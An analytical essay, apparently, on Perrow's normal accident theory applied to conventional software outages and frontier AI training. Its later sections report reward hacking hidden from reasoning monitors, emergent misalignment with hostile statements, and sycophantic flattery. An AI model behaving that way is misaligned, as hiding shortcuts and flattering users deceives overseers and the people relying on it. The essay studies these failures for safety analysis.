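# Linear and complex interactions: Perrow's distinction applied to conventional software and frontier AI

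## What Perrow meant by linear and complex interactions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished between linear and complex interactions among the parts of a system in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated edition 1999), a book about why nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. A linear interaction follows a sequence that people expect or can plainly see. A complex interaction is unfamiliar or unplanned, and the people running the system cannot see it or cannot understand it while it is happening. Perrow argued that a system with enough complex interactions and little slack between its parts will eventually have a serious accident, however carefully people run it.

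Perrow wrote mostly about pipes, valves and hulls, but people now also use his terms to contrast conventional software with frontier AI. In this contrast, conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write out as explicit instructions, counts as linear. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the tools through which they act, counts as complex. No single author makes the whole of that case, and much of it depends on what the two words mean. Perrow did not use "linear" in the sense of straight-line equations, or "complex" to mean large or complicated.

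### The two definitions

In chapter 3, as quoted in a HuffPost review of the book, Perrow defines linear interactions as "those in expected and familiar production or maintenance sequence", along with any that are easy to see even if unplanned. Complex interactions are those in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected sequences, and they are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible".

Visibility is important to Perrow's distinction, because an unplanned interaction is still linear if operators can readily see it. His example in *Normal Accidents* is a crane whose cable fails, so that the load is about to drop on a boiler. No production plan includes that step, but the operator knows exactly what will follow and tries beforehand not to carry loads over the boiler. An interaction can also be complex even though a designer intended it, if people use the connection so rarely that they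 forget about it. At one nuclear plant, workers opened a tap to get purified water for cleaning before anyone had set the other valves on the line, and radioactive gas came out. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course page, retells the case from the 1984 edition.

Perrow says that, strictly speaking, "linear" and "complex" describe interactions, not whole systems. Linear interactions predominate in every system, and even the most linear system has at least one source of complex interactions, its environment, which affects many parts at once. Systems differ in degree, and by less than the labels suggest. The Ohio page puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 per cent in the vulnerable systems and 99 per cent in the others, though these figures seem to be illustrative rather than measured. So neither one baffling interaction nor a long stretch of orderly behaviour is enough to show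 which kind of system it is.

A system's sophistication also doesn't determine whether its interactions are linear or complex. Perrow counts the production of drugs and F-16 fighter planes as linear, although it is far from simple. Universities have little advanced technology and few stages of production, but he counts them as complex.

### Where complex interactions come from

Perrow listed the features that make complex interactions more or less likely. His own encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), has eight pairs.

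| Complex interactions likelier | Linear interactions likelier |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
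| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

Proximity is the easiest source of complex interactions to picture. In *Normal Accidents*, a tanker going up the Mississippi scraped a sunken wreck, which opened a gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engines had no operational connection and interacted only because they were close together. Hours later, a fire crew opened a door and met a series of explosions from three nearly empty gas cylinders that somebody had sensibly stored just inside. The crew thought the oil was still giving off explosive gas, and withdrew.

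A common-mode connection is a part that serves several functions, so its failure affects all of them. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A breakdown halfway along the line will not combine in a surprising way with a fault near the end. A chemical plant, though, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one. This saves fuel, but a failed heat exchanger disturbs both stages at once, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together.

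The remaining features mostly concern what people can know and do. Feedback loops in linear systems tend to be local, so a few simple controls are enough. With wider loops, adjusting one control can change what another does. Ease of substitution matters partly because people with less specialised jobs can stand in for each other and understand each other's work, so they can recognise an odd interaction, as *Book Review* explains.

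Indirect information and limited understanding often occur together. One accident in the book involved a reformer, a furnace in which gas reacts at high temperature. The start-up procedure assumed that lowering the fuel pressure would lower the exit temperature, but this was true only over part of the range. When there was more fuel than the air could burn, the surplus passed through unburned and the exit temperature did not change, so an operator watching only that dial could easily misjudge the setting.

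### Coupling and the four-cell chart

Coupling, Perrow's second dimension, concerns how fast trouble spreads and what people can do in the meantime. A tightly coupled system has little slack and few substitutes for its parts. Its processes cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Designers have to plan the buffers and spares in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder and improvise. Coupling is also a matter of degree. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for the job, and one of them lasted for days.

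In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow treats interaction and coupling as separate axes, which gives a grid of four cells. The two are easy to confuse. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity.

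| | Mostly linear | More complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | University |

A university is a complex system where unexpected interactions happen all the time, and people even value them. Loose coupling helps it cope with them, because another dean can stand in for an absent one, students can take many courses in a different order, and the administration can retract a bad decision. Most manufacturing is also loosely coupled, since it can tolerate delays or switch suppliers, but its interactions are linear.

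The dam is the more instructive case because it shows that the size of a disaster does not determine what kind of accident it was. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one part gives way, nobody can isolate the damage. Other parts fail, and people downstream may die. But an engineer could have predicted how the consequences would follow from the first component's failure. Perrow does not call this a system accident, a term he reserves for accidents like the one at Three Mile Island.

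### Three Mile Island

The accident happened on 28 March 1979 at a plant in Pennsylvania, and Perrow wrote a paper on it for the President's Commission that investigated it. In a reactor of this type, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to a second loop, where steam drives the turbine. *Book Review* follows Perrow's account of the four failures step by step.

The pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because a leak of about a cupful of water set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but two valves left shut after maintenance two days before blocked their flow. The operators checked that the pumps were running but did not know that the flow was blocked, and a repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have alerted them. Heat and pressure rose in the core. A relief valve opened to let pressure out and then stuck open, but the light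 on the control panel indicated that it had closed.

All of this took thirteen seconds. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four failures had happened before, and that staff could easily have handled any of them if it had occurred by itself.

Perrow says in the book that the indicator light failed, but his 1981 article shows that it worked as its builders intended. The light correctly indicated that a signal had gone to the valve, but it was misleading because it could not show whether the valve had moved.

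The operators then made things worse by following their training. Emergency injection was forcing cold water into the core, but no instrument there showed the water level directly. The operators did have readings from the pressuriser, a surge tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks. These were high and rising while pressure in the core was low, which did not fit together. The operators had been taught above all not to let the pressuriser fill with water, so they cut the injection back to about half. Meanwhile, 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of what the core held, poured out through the stuck valve in 140 minutes. Nobody saw what was wrong until someone new arrived some two hours into the accident, and more than half of the core melted.

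The President's Commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow replied that cutting injection could be called an error only in hindsight, and he had decent evidence. Specialists at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, shared the operators' fear of a full pressuriser and had held up a warning memo for months because of it. The company sent out new instructions after the accident, but they proved dangerous at another plant and were changed to something closer to the old ones.

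Perrow also reports that someone had anticipated the interaction before Three Mile Island, though the operators had not. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back injection. An engineer at another utility described the whole dynamic in a memo that reached Babcock & Wilcox eleven months before Three Mile Island. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, from among the some 2,000 event reports that utilities sent the regulator every year. That seems right about how organisations work, but it also means that "unanticipated" has to be read as "unanticipated by those who had to act", which is weaker than "unforeseeable".

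### System accidents, component failures and the word "normal"

A component failure accident, in the definitions that *Book Review* quotes, involves one or more failures "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with a part failing, and either may involve several failures. They differ in whether designers and trained operators could have expected the failures to combine as they did. Dulac and colleagues point out that this scheme leaves out accidents in which every component works as specified but the parts interact unsafely.

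The type of system does not determine the type of accident. Perrow classed nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled, but he classed the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a component failure accident. A piece of zirconium that had been added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Component failures are the norm everywhere. US nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that nine in ten described incidents, in which the damage stays within a single part or unit. The rest were accidents, and he thought perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents, or about 15 to 30 a year. Nearly all of these were far smaller than Three Mile Island.

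"Normal" is an unfortunate word for these accidents, and Perrow himself called it odd. He meant that the system's design makes such accidents possible, and he said explicitly that he was not describing how often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once", he wrote in *Normal Accidents*. Whether such accidents are inevitable is a separate dispute.

Readers have also stretched the term to cover any large technological disaster. *Normal Accidents* (1985), a review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, opens with the gas leak at Bhopal in India and treats it as a demonstration of Perrow's thesis. Princeton University Press's page for the 1999 edition of Perrow's book uses Chernobyl to illustrate how precautions can create new kinds of accident. But in *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not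 truly system accidents. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each, and all three were clearly avoidable.

### The problem of measurement

Perrow says that in the purest system accident nobody did anything seriously wrong. But he also says that the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and his 1981 article mentions three auxiliary pumps that had been out of service for two weeks in breach of federal rules. There may be a reason to treat such failings as background at Three Mile Island and as the cause at Bhopal, but his definitions do not include it.

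Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that it seems wrong in some crucial respects, and that its concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear exactly which accidents it covers. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes Hopkins's criticism of "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling".

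Perrow's lists partly support Hopkins. Limited substitution appears as a sign of both complexity and tight coupling, so the two axes of the chart are not fully independent. How comprehensible a system is also depends on who is looking and when. After the reformer accident, an engineer at the plant wrote that the staff now understood the problem, but feared that the knowledge would fade as people left. On Perrow's definition, the same pipes could become more linear as people learned about them and more complex again as they forgot. That is coherent, but it makes complexity partly a property of the people as well as the machine.

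Frederick Wolf offered a partial reply by trying to measure complexity in one industry, in work that includes *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). As Sammarco describes the method, Wolf modelled a refinery as process units joined by links and nodes. The links are pipes that carry raw material, products and waste, and the nodes are the points where pipes and units meet and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, links and nodes, along with knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index of the largest number of states the plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

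Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and also found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its record of accidental releases. He treated resources as an aspect of coupling, and suggested that managers can tighten coupling through their budgets even where the chemistry does not require it.

This supports the theory, since the two properties do seem to go with more accidents, but less directly than it appears to. Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions of every sort, and Perrow held that most accidents are component failures, so we can't tell from the totals how many came from interactions that nobody anticipated. An index built from units, links and nodes will also tend to rise with the size of a plant, which Perrow had said was not what he meant by complexity.

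The index also applies only to refineries. It depends on pipes, process units and knowledge of how oil refining works. Universities and dams have nothing obviously equivalent to a node, so the index cannot be used to place different kinds of system on Perrow's chart. Sammarco had to devise a separate set of measures for computer systems.

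## Is conventional software linear?

The argument that conventional software is linear starts with how people make it. Programmers write each step as an explicit instruction and usually divide the program into modules that exchange data only through stated interfaces. Engineers can test each module separately and then test the interfaces. When something goes wrong, they can often reproduce the fault by running the program again with the same inputs, then trace it to a line of code. In Perrow's table, these are direct information, segregated subsystems and extensive understanding, all features of linear systems.

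Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) make a similar claim in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They put conventional software at the bottom of their scales for autonomy and goal complexity because it "just does what it's programmed to do" and surprises people only through bugs. But those scales rate whether a program pursues goals, not how its parts interact. Bugs are also a large exception. Perrow's accidents begin with something failing, so a bug is where one would look for a complex interaction.

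### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A disaster from the 1991 Gulf War is a good example for the view that conventional software is linear. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles guarding the nearby air base never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a clock.

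Once the Patriot's radar has detected a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes only signals from a window around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer converted to seconds using registers that held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the stored value was slightly too small. Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), calculated that it was short by about one part in 2²⁰, or 0.0001 per cent. Over 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error comes to 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.343 seconds. GAO's figures show the error growing with running time.

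| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the target fell outside the window, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

People could have predicted all of this. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system lost its target at a shift of 50 per cent, which it would reach after 20 hours at the same rate. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to calculate that limit because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run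 times", but did not say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts that the Patriot was complex and tightly coupled but argues that this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. It attributes the accident to the gap between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

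That verdict seems right, but the reason isn't enough by itself. Perrow counted Three Mile Island as a system accident despite an engineer's earlier warning, and the crew at Dhahran knew little more than the operators at Three Mile Island had. A better reason is that the missed Scud followed from the clock error in a sequence an engineer could have worked out in advance. Perrow did not claim the case for his theory either. In a draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2008), he called it a management failure and faulted the battery's managers for ignoring the warning they had received and never rebooting. This is harsh, given how vague the warning was.

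According to Skeel, the clock error should have been harmless on its own, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same tiny proportion, the difference between them is almost exactly right. But programmers had modified the roughly twenty-year-old software to cope with fast missiles, and had added a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. So the computer subtracted a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way. The errors no longer cancelled, which made the old flaw dangerous.

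That is an unplanned interaction in a fairly small program. The Patriot was not wholly transparent to US commanders either. They refused to attach external data recorders because they feared an unexpected shutdown, and so gave up the best record of its performance.

### Two versions of a light controller

Hopkins had complained that nobody could measure complexity in Perrow's sense, and Sammarco tried to measure it for software. His test system was a simulated controller for the lights in one office. It used movement, daylight and door sensors, kept the light at a chosen level, and let people override it by hand. Sammarco compared a more complex version with a less complex one. Thirty-two volunteers from the US government institute where he worked did three sets of everyday tasks with both versions, and after each set they rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was. He discarded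 the data from four volunteers who gave almost nothing but top ratings while observers recorded much lower ones.

To measure the system itself, Sammarco drew its requirements as a graph, with variables as points and dependencies as arrows. He calculated 15 measures from it. One was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the graph, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of points plus two.

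If four points stand in a row, joined by three arrows, the measure is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so there is one path. If instead the first point leads to all the others, the second leads to the third, the fourth and back to itself, and the third leads to the fourth, there are seven arrows and the measure is 7 − 4 + 2 = 5. The measure rises because there are more connections, even though the number of parts is the same. This is an advantage over Wolf's refinery index, which tends to rise with the size of the plant.

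The volunteers found the more complex version less predictable, giving it median ratings between 2.4 and 2.7 out of five, compared with 4.3 to 5 for the simpler one. The gaps for observability and usability were smaller. Five of the 15 measures, including two forms of cyclomatic complexity, correlated with the ratings, which got worse as the measures rose. The correlations ranged in strength from 0.27, barely above Sammarco's cut-off of 0.25, to 0.54.

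The study covered only one system, and most of the volunteers were technical staff who were used to computers. It recorded their impressions of a light controller, not accidents. Sammarco says the measures might not work elsewhere and cannot predict outcomes. But both versions only controlled office lights, and people still found one much harder to predict. This is modest evidence that software with a single narrow job can be more or less linear depending on how its parts connect.

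### Perrow on software

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed software failures among the newer kinds of risky system, rather than treating software as a safe, linear exception. He also doubted that engineers can always reproduce a fault. In the 2008 draft, an Intel manager told him that two laboratories running "exactly the same test" very often could not get the same failure, or sometimes needed weeks to get it.

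Perrow also argued there that faulty code rarely causes a failure by itself. His example was a Mars orbiter that had worked for more than nine years when controllers sent it new software. An ordinary coding error overwrote two memory addresses, and the solar panels stopped turning towards the sun. The orbiter then went into safe mode, as its designers intended, but in that mode its radiators happened to face the sun, so the battery overheated and controllers lost the spacecraft.

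Perrow made his boldest claim about software, which concerned the Y2K problem, in the postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. Many programs stored the year as two digits and could misread the date when 2000 arrived. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) quotes him as writing that Y2K "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". He thought nobody could fully anticipate the small failures or imagine how they would interact. He had particular reason to worry about old code, because he thought computer programs had grown in a similar way to refineries. In the same edition, as extracted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, he discusses refineries that had become complex over 70 years as people added and replaced processes, until nobody there remembered the whole history.

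Y2K caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. According to *Normal Accidents*, a March 2000 review of the new edition, Perrow had already said that a quiet day would mean either that systems were less interdependent than people thought or, more likely, that the preparations had worked. This makes Y2K a poor test of his theory, since he would have counted a disaster as support and had an explanation ready for a calm day.

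If the Y2K preparations worked, they suggest that programmers can avoid a system accident by removing failures before they combine, provided they know what to look for. Programmers knew the Y2K fault and its date years ahead, so they could search for it and did not have to imagine every way in which the failures might combine.

By the published version of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011), Perrow was less worried about faulty code than about how companies put it together. He says that faulty code is everywhere but had not yet had catastrophic consequences for society. It becomes dangerous when it is part of an integrated architecture, in which components throughout the system depend on one another. In a modular architecture, components depend heavily on others in the same module but little on those outside it, so an error is less likely to spread. Integrated designs are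 often cheaper and quicker to build because more functions share the same parts, but those parts are common-mode connections, and engineers can test the design only as a whole.

Perrow's evidence comes from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one component affects others. After programmers rewrote the Mozilla browser to make it less complex, it was more modular than a Linux system. So the same sort of program can be integrated or modular, depending on what its builders choose.

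Perrow's article is mostly about hackers and Microsoft Windows, and he admits that he cannot prove his claim that insecure software, much of it Microsoft's, is the source of the problem. He also considers the internet robust because its users run so many different configurations. He explicitly excludes from his discussion the domain name system (DNS), the part of the internet that turns a service's name into a machine's numerical address.

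### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Fourteen years later, a DNS fault set off an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The outage affected AWS's northern Virginia region from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* does not use Perrow's terms, but it gives enough detail for readers to apply them.

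The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into the DNS records. AWS runs the copies independently, in separate locations, so that the system can survive the loss of one. The failure went as follows:

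1. One Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, and it did not check again.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time the slow Enactor put its old plan into force for the database's main address.
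4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. Every numerical address for the database's main name disappeared, and the records were left in a state that no Enactor could update.

Nobody had planned for the slow Enactor and the clean-up to interact this way. Each followed rules that make sense separately, and they could collide only because AWS had several Enactors for safety. Nobody had time to step in, because the deletion was automatic and took effect at once. New connections to the database immediately began to fail. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes and had restored them by 2:25 am.

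This did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it through regular checks. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring while the database was unreachable. Once it came back, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish. The manager then queued more work to try again, so the recovery set off a feedback loop.

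The problem was that each attempt to renew a lease had a time limit, and any that missed it had to start again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers moved carefully to avoid causing further trouble. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, and by 5:28 the leases were restored.

New virtual servers could then start, but some had no working connections because of a backlog of network settings. AWS also runs load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and a separate program checks their health. That program brought new servers into service before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed although the equipment was healthy. Later checks passed, so equipment kept dropping out of the DNS records and returning. A failed check no longer reliably meant a faulty machine, which made it a little like the valve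 light at Three Mile Island.

This switching overloaded the checking program, and an automatic safeguard began taking usable capacity out of service. Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 am. Engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36, and the connection errors stopped.

Component failure is a fair description of the first three hours of the outage. One bug in the DNS system cut services off from a database they needed, and they naturally failed. That description doesn't explain the lease collapse or the false health checks, which came after the DNS records were restored and which nobody seems to have anticipated.

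The coupling was partly tight and partly loose. There was no slack at the start, but engineers later had hours to slow the work down, restart machines and switch things off, and virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy. Several of the fixes AWS announced would loosen the coupling further, including a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail and better control over how fast work enters a crowded queue.

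AWS later reconstructed the failure in detail. Explicit instructions help with this because engineers can read the code and see why each step followed. But Perrow's distinction depends on what people can see and understand while the interaction is happening, so an interaction can be complex even if engineers can trace it afterwards.

Every program in this chain had a narrow job, such as applying a plan, renewing a lease or checking a server. None of them pursued goals in Williams and Yampolskiy's sense, and they mostly did what programmers had written. But a program with a narrow purpose doesn't necessarily interact linearly. That depends on what else its actions can affect and whether people can follow the effects. A small, bounded program such as an office light controller can be largely linear, while a network of equally narrow programs that share a database and DNS records is not.

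## Why frontier AI is said to have complex interactions

Early machine translation ran in separate steps. One labelled each word's part of speech, another found equivalents in the target language, and a later one added the right word endings. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) explains that each step needed its own checks, which flagged errors before they could spread. A modern system does the whole job with one neural network, a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the outputs are good. It has no checkpoints between the input sentence and its translation, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will handle a sentence it hasn't seen.

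Bianchi and colleagues added two points to Perrow's chart, one for current AI and one for future AI. They considered current AI highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future models to interact directly and become tightly coupled as well, like nuclear plants. Their claim that few systems connected models isn't quite consistent with their statement that many language applications were already chains of models passing errors along.

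They also proposed two factors that Perrow's chart lacks, availability and incompleteness. Few people can get hold of a nuclear reactor, but anyone can download an AI model and run it on ordinary hardware, so a failure could start almost anywhere. AI systems are incomplete in that they work only up to some level of accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar data. They ask whether we would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Availability creates more opportunities for accidents, and incompleteness causes more of the small failures that can start one, but neither factor describes how a system's parts interact.

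In the essay, which they submitted in 2022, they wrote that AI systems were highly specialised for single tasks and could not take on work they were not designed for. A frontier model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions with the same weights. This probably strengthens their argument, because more functions now depend on one network.

### Perrow's features in a frontier model

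Bianchi and colleagues do not go through Perrow's list of features that make complex interactions more likely. Most of these features have some counterpart in a frontier model, but a few match only loosely.

A model's weights closely resemble a common-mode connection because they serve everything the model does. Training that changes them for one purpose can also change how the model does other things. The resemblance is weaker once training ends, since weights do not wear out or break in use.

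Frontier AI also has a close counterpart to Perrow's multiple, interacting controls. Developers steer training with several reward signals, which score a model's answers on different qualities, such as correctness and safety. Strengthening one signal reduces the relative influence of the others.

Feedback loops appear when developers train models on the output of models. Bianchi and colleagues mention systems that use one model's output as the reward for training another. Each cycle of these loops takes a round of training, so they act more slowly than the loops in Perrow's plants, which could take effect while an operator was still reading the dials.

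Developers also have to rely on indirect information. They cannot observe how a model will behave in general, so they use test scores and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Often a second model does the scoring. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, which is useful but far from exact. Written reasoning can be worse, because it can mislead developers. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that an AI that gives a misleading explanation is harder to fix than one that reports only that something has gone wrong.

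Limited understanding hardly needs translating. Developers know the training procedure in detail but can explain only parts of what the resulting network does.

Perrow's criteria of proximity and substitution fit frontier AI less well. Concepts in a network are "close" only by analogy, because a failure cannot spread physically from one to the next as a leak can between compartments. Engineers cannot easily replace one faulty part of a network, but they can replace the whole model with an earlier version, which is much easier than replacing a reactor.

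### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found some of the best evidence for complex interactions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, all of them computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026) of the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile to people, to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. When the researchers asked for philosophical reflections, for example, the fine-tuned model answered that AI should enslave humanity.

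They called this emergent misalignment, and their controls help to show what caused it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. Training on those examples also changed the shared weights, so sharing weights cannot be the whole explanation. The purpose that the examples implied for the code seems to have mattered too.

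The original test had only eight questions, so the 20 per cent figure is a weak guide to how often such a model misbehaves in general. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 13 data sets and used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and toxic content. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They trained each combination of model and data set only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

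Other researchers have found the effect less reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently when the researchers repeated the training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training could reverse the misalignment, but most of that recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

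These results suggest that emergent misalignment is less general than it seemed, but not that it is more linear. If answer length or the choice of model can determine whether bad behaviour spreads, developers will find it harder to predict what a round of fine-tuning will do.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A second case involved interactions between changes that a company had made on purpose. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

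OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which a model became sycophantic. The company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This update changed how the model used people's feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

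Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one. Developers then add a thumbs-up signal that counts half as much and scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. The flattering answer's combined score is now higher by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1, so training makes answers like it more common. Although the arithmetic is simple, the interaction can be complex in Perrow's sense if nobody expects the result.

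OpenAI's measurements did not show the problem. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update.

This is the closest of the three cases to Perrow's account of several small causes combining, but it isn't a clean example. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it is easy to guess that rewarding a model for pleasing people will make it flatter them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people too often blame disasters on unforeseeable interactions when organisations knew the hazards and did not act, which describes part of what happened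 here. OpenAI also published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the combination and how much from the thumbs-up signal.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's case concerns a method developers use to monitor a model. In training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can sometimes catch this by reading the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning too.

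Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and did not produce any model that Google released. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

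If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking fast.

This resembles the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. The Google case is worse in one respect, because training made the written reasoning less informative, while the valve light stayed as accurate as it had always been. But the interaction was not especially mysterious, since penalising a model for writing about shortcuts encourages it to stop writing about them. Google presents the run as an example of why it does not normally penalise reasoning.

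*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a less obvious case, found while trying to reproduce earlier experiments with open models. The researchers used a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. They were surprised that the model learned to take shortcuts while writing reasoning that made it look as if it were solving the problem. Because the penalty was general and did not target talk of shortcuts, this is better evidence of an unexpected interaction.

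### What counts as a component

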